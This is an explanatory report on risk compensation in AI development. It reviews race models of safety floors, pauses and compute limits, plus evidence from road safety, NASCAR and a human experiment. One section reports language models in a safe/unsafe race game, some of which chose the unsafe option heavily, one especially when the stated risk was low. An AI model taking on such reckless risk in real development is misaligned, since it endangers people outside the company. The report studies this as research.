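The benefit of the floor depends heavily on where the labs get the extra 20 points of compute. Gan reports only the racing outcome. In the table below, the risk figures for the other floor cases are calculated from the model's equations, assuming all three labs respond in the same way.

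| Case | Capability research | Customers | Takeoff | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, labs race | 50% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% floor, compute comes from capability research | 30% | 45% | 21 months | 36% |
| 25% floor, compute comes from customers | 50% | 25% | 18 months | 46% |
| 25% floor, labs race | 75% | 0% | 16 months | 54% |
| 25% floor and 70% for customers | 5% | 70% | 33 months | 12% |

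If the labs kept capability research at 50 percent, the floor would lower the risk to 46 percent, but they race faster, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction. Gan finds a similar proportion when safety research becomes more productive and its share stays at 5 percent. If productivity rose by 25 percent and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, the labs raise capability research to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Over the range of improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

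This is much less compensation than in Trammell's basic case, where a single developer offsets the whole safety gain or more. One likely reason is that Gan's labs can reach the final system sooner but cannot make it more capable, and diminishing returns limit how much sooner they can reach it. So in both models developers offset at least part of a safety floor, but the amount depends on whether they can still increase capability or only speed.

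The jump to 75 percent research also depends on the unrealistic assumption that labs lose nothing by cutting customers off, because customer revenue isn't part of their payoff. A real company would probably protect some of that revenue and take part of the compute from research, so the floor would probably work better than it does in Gan's race. Under the same assumption, labs in the baseline would move the compute that serves customers into safety research without any rule, but Gan prevents this by fixing the safety share.

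### Limits on research speed

Capping every lab's research share at the same level stops the labs from using better safety to go faster. Gan calculates that if all three labs had to use the same share, 0.06 percent of compute would maximize their joint payoff. The takeoff then lasts 69 months and carries a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. That is close to a halt, and the calculation leaves out what customers and the rest of the world would gain or lose from the delay.

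If the rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best common share is 7.7 percent, which gives a takeoff of 30 months and a risk of 47 percent. Most of the benefit of the common rule therefore comes from its length. A government that will tolerate only a year of delay gets little more from this speed limit than from the 25 percent floor.

The two kinds of rule work much better together. The AI Futures Project's combination of a safety floor and a customer minimum leaves 5 percent of compute for capability research. With that share and no extra safety work, the risk in Gan's model is 40 percent, and adding the floor lowers it to about 12 percent. The floor removes roughly three quarters of the remaining cumulative hazard when the labs cannot speed up, and less than half when they can.

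That estimate is probably too favourable. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5 points of capability research would. The takeoff would then last about 28 months instead of 33. A company could also get around the customer minimum by selling compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' activity.

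### One lab's restraint

A lab worried about the danger could slow down by itself. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction when the same limit binds all three labs. A milder cut achieves a similar share of the reduction from a common rule. If one lab cuts to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent when all three are held to that level.

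Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab itself, which had been producing a third of the danger. Even if its rivals didn't respond, the risk would fall to about 61 percent under the model's formula. A cautious lab also can't count on its rivals slowing down. When the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab gets anyway, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up.

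A pledge by all three labs would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. At the common share, a month of delay is worth far less than the 8.3 percent a racing lab demands. Gan therefore concludes that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race. Its audits can lower risk only by improving safety work, and the results for the 25 percent floor suggest how much of that reduction the labs would offset. Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from a model of the accord that leaves out the possibility of an auditor's findings leading a board to postpone a release.

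The race is also faster and riskier with more competitors. Two racing labs put 11 percent of compute into capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four put in the maximum of 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. A rule costly enough to drive one lab out of the race could therefore slow the others, at least when the labs are as similar as these.

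Gan finds that requiring the labs to publish their capability findings immediately would slow them without setting their speed. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger of all three, so they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. The AI Futures Project's plan to make companies publish their safety research would not have this effect, because they could keep their capability research private.

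### When one developer is ahead

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that have the same technology and preferences and differ only in that one starts ahead. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate $g$, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, the hazard depends on how far beyond it the firm is. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises, and falls at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

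Under what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower always races. The leader may race for a while, but then it waits until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at the rate $g$. Whether profit-seeking firms will do this depends on the effective hazard, which is a single number for how dangerous a race from the threshold would be:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, both firms make more by racing, and permanent pacing from a level start is impossible.
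- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm does what it expects of the other.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

A rule could achieve the most with the least enforcement in the middle range, where both firms prefer pacing and each only needs to expect it of the other. In the low range, a speed limit would bind both firms, and both would want to break it. Even in the high range, pacing doesn't guarantee safety from every starting point. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while leaving it exposed to the danger.

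Faster progress in safety favours pacing in this model. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and a constant hazard above the threshold, speeding up safety from $g = 0.5$ to $g = 0.7$ lowers the two cutoffs, from 0.5 to 0.3 and from 1 to 0.6. At a hazard of 0.8, racing would then no longer be an equilibrium. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety makes the labs race faster, mainly because safety knowledge there reduces the danger at any speed, so going slowly achieves less. Here, a threshold that moves faster lets firms grow faster without any danger, so they give up less by staying behind it. They still use the whole safety gain to go faster, but can do so safely provided they know where the threshold is.

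### A rule that freezes the gap

A uniform pause stops both firms at once and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A speed limit that holds both to the rate $g$ does the same at the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh don't study such rules, but one of their examples allows a comparison. In it, the leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. The values below are each firm's expected profits as a multiple of its starting profit rate. Fudenberg and Koh report the leader's value from racing, and the others follow from their formulas.

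| What the firms do | Leader | Follower | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 | Rising |
| Leader keeps to the threshold, follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 | None |
| A rule holds both to the safe speed from the start | 0.400 | 0.400 | None |

Both firms do better under the rule than in a race, but the rule is no safer than voluntary pacing. It protects the leader's advantage by stopping the follower from catching up, even though catching up would have added no danger. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents, and in this example a rule that treats both firms alike would have that effect.

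The case for a uniform rule depends on the leader being unwilling to slow down on its own. If the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, slowing down is worth only 0.340 to the leader, so it races, and a uniform rule would then remove real danger. A regulator who could bind only the leader would also remove the danger, but would leave the leader worse off. The choice between these options depends partly on whether followers are themselves dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower adds nothing to the hazard until it overtakes, but in practice a company that is behind may have weaker safeguards.

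### The lead as time for safety work

A leader that can afford to wait may spend its lead on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long it can do so before a follower draws level. The paper concerns two countries, but its leader and follower are generic roles. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month, so it fades as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

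$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u),$$

where $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. The more the follower depends on the leader, the longer it takes to catch up. In Gan's scenario it is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, so it needs 12 months. These figures are again assumptions, which Gan takes mostly from the AI Futures Project. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, so a lead over a rival of similar size allows much less safety work.

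The leader can greatly reduce the danger by using up its lead. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both sides race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause. The mutual pause adds little in the first year, but it preserves the leader's lead and can continue, lowering the risk to 7 percent after 24 months. All these figures assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both sides, for example by a defensive intervention. If the follower instead keeps developing until it also finishes, the risk is still 79 percent after a 24-month mutual pause.

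A uniform pause therefore gives the leader time for safety work without reducing its capability lead, which it can still use for safety later. But compute grows during the pause, so a follower closes the same gap faster once it resumes. Gan puts the catch-up time at 12 months when the pause begins, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A leader that had planned to wait a year after the pause ended could no longer do so without being caught.

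The pause also prevents developers from choosing when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and stronger AI systems can do more of the safety research. It objects to a fixed limit on research compute because most of the extra time would come while AI capabilities are still low. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. A leader might go quickly at first and use its lead to slow down during those months, but a pause on a fixed date would prevent this.

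Waiting until late in the takeoff to slow down is risky if the follower keeps racing. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a rule that slows progress most at high capability. Gan finds that if the follower is racing, such a rule makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall, because the follower can catch up just when systems are most dangerous. Requiring developers to reserve minimum shares of compute for safety work and for serving customers spreads the delay more evenly over the takeoff.

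A limit can also be so strict that the leader loses its lead. In the same scenario, a leader must keep at least 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research to stay ahead of a racing follower indefinitely. The common share of 0.06 percent from Gan's racing model is far below that, so it would work only if the rule also bound the follower. The 7.7 percent share and the AI Futures Project's 5 percent are above the minimum.

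### Hidden capability

Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can't see what their rivals have built. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company keeps a model internal for a time $L$ before deploying it, and that rivals can observe it only then. A company that secretly races during that time gains a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival can respond. Even if the rival then races too, the first company keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

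When the danger is low, pacing is unstable however short the deployment lag, and when the danger is high enough, it is stable at any lag. In between, pacing is stable only up to a maximum lag $L^*$, which rises steeply with the danger. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives an $L^*$ of 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. The time units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter. Firms can tolerate about seven times as much secrecy at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because they would lose more in a race.

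Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. The evaluator would have to share its findings with the other companies. An audit that only the company's own board sees may improve safety work, but it would not shorten the time a rival could race without being seen. Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule might help, because the project expects that companies would then usually release a model to the public before using it for their own research. Rivals would therefore see a new model before it could speed up work on the next one.

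## Evidence of risk compensation on roads and in AI race experiments

In Trammell's model, a developer may take enough extra risk to cancel an entire safety gain or even outweigh it. In Gan's model, racing labs cancel about a quarter of the gain. Both results follow from the modellers' assumptions. Measurements of risk compensation come mostly from driving, where researchers have disagreed about its size for fifty years.

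### Car safety regulation

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In a 1975 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether these rules had saved lives. He used the relationship between published death rates and economic and other variables to judge the rules' effect. He theorized that drivers choose how much risk to take, so a driver in a safer car may give up some of the protection to travel faster.

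Peltzman was most confident in his finding that the rules had not affected the highway death rate, as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. That would be complete compensation, with some of the harm shifted to people the rules did not protect. Peltzman was more cautious in his 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, where he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

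Peltzman inferred reckless driving from death rates, which change for many reasons. If more people ride motorcycles, for example, more motorcyclists die even if car drivers behave as before. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) adjusted the model for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved and dropped some indirect measures that he thought distorted it. The revised model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrian deaths.

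Four years later, Robertson (1981) used much better data in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*. He analyzed records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, controlling for the type and age of the vehicle and the type of regulation. He estimated that about 37,000 more people would have died in those four years without the federal standards. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account implies they should have had more.

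This is strong evidence against complete compensation, but it doesn't rule out partial compensation. Dual brakes help drivers avoid hitting pedestrians, so these collisions could become rarer even if drivers took slightly more risk. People who drive newer cars may also be more careful to begin with, which would hide some compensation.

The dispute continued after Robertson's second paper. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, noted that many researchers thought the standards had failed to save lives. Later work on seat-belt laws gave Peltzman less support. The blog post *Peltzman Effect* lists a study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav among those that found a much weaker effect or none.

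### Motor racing

Risk compensation is easier to look for in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, than on public roads, because the cars are similar, drivers must use the required equipment, and most races take place in dry conditions. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used race and accident data from 1972 to 1993 to test whether drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

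*NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, though total injuries still fell. Accidents also became more common among five long-serving drivers examined separately, including Richard Petty, so the increase did not come only from newcomers.

Suppose an accident in a 10 percent safer car is 10 percent less likely to injure the driver, and 2 percent more reckless driving causes 2 percent more accidents. Injuries then fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10, so the more reckless driving offsets a little under a fifth of the safety gain. Accidents would have to rise by 11 percent to cancel the whole gain.

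Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the rule that introduced the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash. They compared races and found strong evidence that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. This is close to the pattern Peltzman described. The device protects only its wearer, but extra crashes also endanger mechanics and spectators.

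Racing drivers have more reason to compensate than ordinary motorists. A slightly riskier pass can win a race, while a motorist who drives more aggressively saves a few minutes at best. Racing drivers also know what protection they have, whereas a motorist who has never heard of an energy-absorbing steering column can't respond to it by driving faster. Sobel himself said in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007) that NASCAR drivers differ from ordinary motorists.

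If racing does show more compensation than ordinary driving, the small effect Sobel and Nesbit found in racing makes complete compensation on public roads even less plausible. The comparison is only suggestive, because racing drivers have a separate reason for caution. They lose the race if they wreck the car, even if they are unhurt.

### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent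 chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

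The table compares what people did with what the rules rewarded. The three earnings columns are calculated from the game's rules for players who make the same choice in every round. In every group, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe would earn 5.4 units on average.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
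|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe had an expected payoff almost nine times that of two who always chose Unsafe, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the 340 people who completed it did not.

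The 10 percent group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. The groups were not closely matched, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

Lowering the maximum risk is a safety improvement, so the experiment also gives a rough measure of risk compensation. A winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time would have a 51 percent chance of a setback when the maximum risk is 90 percent, and a 5.6 percent chance when it is 10 percent. If the winner instead chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the lower maximum, the chance would be 6.4 percent. By this calculation, the extra Unsafe choices offset less than 2 percent of the safety gain.

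But players could not have compensated much more than that. Someone who chose Unsafe in every round of the 10 percent game would still have only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The game had no faster or more dangerous option, so it imposed something like the upper limit on useful capability in Trammell's model.

### What made players choose Unsafe

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, for example a 70 percent chance compared with 50 percent. The association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$) in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the association in the first regression may therefore reflect pairs who played recklessly throughout.

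Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles as a measure of risk preference, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. A company's attitude to risk could still matter, because a gamble over about a pound may reveal little about how someone would run a company.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and it was not significant when the regression left out each player's first choice ($p = 0.113$). When both had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that the leader was instead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of being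 behind is also hard to separate from the effect of the rival's choices, since a player can fall behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe more often.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one. The effect of the rival's last move fits the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but no participant played under a rule that could have changed what the players expected of each other.

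### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22 percent of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

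Each model's play was also more uniform than the human group's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Opus 5 sequence fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The best predictor of moves also differed between models. It was the rival's last move for Sonnet 5, as it was for people, but position in the race for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

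Opus 5 is an extreme example of risk compensation. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. By the game's formula, a winner's chance of a setback was therefore near zero in the more dangerous game and about 10 percent in the safer one. Trammell's model predicts this reversal for a developer with a positive $k$. The choices also make sense given the payoffs, because two Unsafe players have a slightly higher expected payoff than two Safe players at 10 percent and a far lower one at 90 percent.

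The models may not have worked this out, however. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. In the models they tested for sensitivity to wording, describing a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse increased Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

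Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people for testing how a safety rule would work. A researcher who used only GPT-5-nano would conclude that players are cautious, and one who used only Gemini would conclude the opposite. But the results do illustrate a problem for uniform rules, because the same reduction in danger made one player much more reckless and left others almost unchanged. The average across players would not show this difference.

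### What carries over to AI developers

Drivers bear much of the risk they create, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. This difference doesn't necessarily make developers compensate more than drivers, because a company that ignores harm to others has no restraint for their sake to relax when a rule makes them safer. Studies of drivers can't measure how much developers are holding back.

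Drivers also get frequent feedback from near misses and minor crashes, while a developer worried about a rare catastrophe has to rely on tests and judgment. NASCAR drivers offset about a fifth of their safety gain by taking more risk, but because of this difference, that figure is not an estimate for AI. The racing evidence does support the more general point that competitors can respond to better protection by taking more risk and still end up safer overall.

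The experiment with people is closer to AI in its subject, but the players' situation was unlike that of AI companies. They were individuals with a few pounds at stake, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. They didn't answer to customers, boards or regulators. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people watch their rivals than it is of how a company would respond to a safety floor.

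None of these studies observed an AI developer responding to a safety rule. To measure how much risk compensation a 25 percent safety floor causes, researchers would need to know how each developer divided its compute before and after the floor took effect. They would also need the capability, release date and safeguards of each model, including models the developer uses only internally. Finally, they would have to measure how dangerous each system is separately from how boldly the developer uses it, much as the racing studies separate injuries from accidents.

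Data on the effects of a new AI safety rule would have to cover several years. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*. An AI rule could likewise make companies more cautious for a short time, or companies could change their plans before it takes effect.

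Finding a comparison group would be harder. NASCAR holds many races a year, but METR's comparison of safety policies covered only twelve companies. Their models also change so quickly that a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the rule with the effects of other changes. Researchers could compare developers that must do more safety work to meet the floor with developers that already do more than it requires, but the two groups probably differ in other ways too. A government could help by introducing the floor at different times for different companies, though this would treat them unequally for a while.

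Researchers would have to measure the outcome by counting lesser incidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face, because they could not wait for catastrophes. A rule that improves reporting would raise that count even if companies had become safer, so reporting standards would have to be in place before the safety floor.

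## Compute limits and the inputs they leave free

A developer that reaches a compute limit can still make its models more capable by improving its algorithms and data.

### What a limit on training compute leaves open

A large language model uses compute at several stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text. During post-training, its developer trains it further, for example by rewarding good answers. The finished model also uses compute to answer each request, which is called inference. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs, post-training and inference.

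A $10^{25}$ FLOP limit under this definition would prohibit larger final pretraining runs but leave a developer at least four other ways to gain capability.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses an estimate that they cut it by a factor of about 3 each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6. If the newer estimate is right, a developer that bought no chips for a year would end the year able to do what would have taken about six times as many chips at the start.

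The developer can also let its model use more compute on each answer. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, adopt the hypothesis that a model with half the training compute performs equally well if it gets twice the inference compute. A developer whose training compute fell to a tenth would then need ten times the inference compute for every answer, which makes more sense for a few valuable tasks, such as its own research, than for serving millions of customers. Extra inference compute probably also helps less as developers add more of it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point to sharply diminishing returns from extra inference on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

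Distillation lets a developer train a new model to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model may have taken far more compute than the limit allows, because its training isn't part of the new model's final run. If every developer faces the same limit, this option should eventually run out, because nobody will be allowed to train a much larger model to imitate.

Finally, a developer can continue training a model it already has. Of the four proposals with numerical limits in *How to Catch a GPU*, only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also sets a strict limit on post-training, at $10^{23}$ FLOP. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so this limit would let someone add only about 2 percent to the model's training compute.

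| Option | Developers in the best position to use it | What would restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Those with strong researchers, even if they have few chips | Restrictions on research |
| More inference | Those with large data centres | Limits on chips or on inference |
| Distillation | Anyone with access to a stronger model | Limits on access, or a wider definition of training compute |
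| Further training | Owners of strong existing models, and anyone who can download one | A separate post-training limit |

### Why the same limit costs some developers more

A developer's *effective compute* is its raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. For example, a leader might train with $10^{26}$ FLOP while a follower trains with $10^{25}$ but has algorithms that achieve three times as much per operation. If the leader's efficiency is 1, its effective compute is $10^{26}$ and the follower's is $3 \times 10^{25}$. A limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP on both then cuts the leader's effective compute by 90 percent and leaves the follower's unchanged. This puts the follower ahead by a factor of three, unless the leader copies its methods.

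A leader with both more chips and better algorithms would stay ahead, but by less. Two developers training at the limit differ only in their algorithms and data, so the extra chips the leader has already bought give it no advantage in pretraining. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the leader needs about 25 months to regain its old effective compute, or 15 months if they improve sixfold. The follower also improves during that time, so the leader may not regain its old lead even when it regains its old capability.

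But the leader still owns its data centres, and can use them for inference, for producing training data and for running more experiments at once than the follower can. So although a limit on training runs restricts the leader more than the follower, it also leaves the leader more ways to compensate. A limit on hardware would remove much of that advantage. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* combine their training limits with strict limits on processing speed, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

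### How much compute algorithmic research needs

If finding better algorithms took enormous amounts of compute, a strict enough limit would restrict that option as well. Barnett tested this on 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in three earlier models from the same families. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the compute for all the models its researchers had trained and to calculate the speed of their hardware. Some papers gave too little information for one of the two figures.

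The following examples show how widely the requirements vary. A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and an H100 performs about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | Purpose | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic architecture of language models | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |
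| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

A cap of roughly $10^{21}$ FLOP, the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the catalogued innovations. A cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half, though not always the same ones. ZeRO needed the equivalent of 50 H100s but hardly any total compute, because researchers can test such a method without training a whole model. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible total compute.

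Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Actual proposals also set looser limits than these caps. The *International Agreement* requires no approval for training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP, and it allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. About half of the catalogue falls well within each limit. Barnett and the agreement's other drafters therefore want to restrict research as well.

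Losing half of all innovations could still slow progress a great deal. The catalogue counts each innovation once, however useful it was, so the permitted half could account for much more or much less than half of the proportional gains. If it accounted for half, a threefold improvement each year would become a 1.7-fold one, and making up for a tenfold cut in training compute would take just over four years instead of two.

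The compute figures are uncertain too. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later tests at full scale, so the research used more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers at leading labs had plenty of compute and little reason to economize, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. The catalogue doesn't cover post-training or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is less informative about the developers that a compute limit would affect most.

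A compute cap might also slow research more in the future than it would now. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the total compute used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Part of this growth may have occurred because researchers had more chips available, in which case they could manage with less.

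### Whether less compute means slower research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute a much larger role. In their model, algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $E$ is the compute used for experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ expresses how much additional experiments help, and $\beta$ how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. To keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, developers have to keep increasing $E$. If the growth of compute for training and experiments halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

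If a regulator froze $E$, algorithms would keep improving, but ever more slowly in proportional terms. With $\beta = 1$, for illustration, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year. If algorithms were improving threefold a year when the freeze began, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute would take about eight years, compared with about two if threefold progress continued.

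That result requires a limit on experiments. A limit on the size of training runs leaves $E$ free, so developers could move chips from training to experiments. In this model, such a limit would stop the growth of training compute without stopping the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

The evidence for the model is limited. Within two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as Whitfill and colleagues expected, but they don't consider this decisive. The comparison also doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments, the question that matters most for a compute limit. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than labour, holds research back. If AI systems did most of the research, a company could turn inference compute into more research labour, and progress might be much faster than the model allows.

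Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that it is not publicly known how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100s too small to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of several of the most important improvements vary with scale. A developer that wants to know which ideas will advance the frontier therefore needs a larger cluster, which is easier to detect. A training limit could slow progress by preventing these larger tests, even if it allowed every small experiment.

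Closing off the algorithmic option completely would require intrusive rules. Scher lists 28 ways to help enforce limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, full-time auditors inside AI companies and automated review of their code. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls that figure speculative.

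### When developers with less money catch up

Even without a compute limit, additional spending may eventually buy only a small advantage. Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, the error in a model's predictions of text. In the estimate they use, the lowest loss a developer can reach with compute $C$ is

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

More compute reduces the first term by smaller and smaller amounts, and nothing reduces the 1.7.

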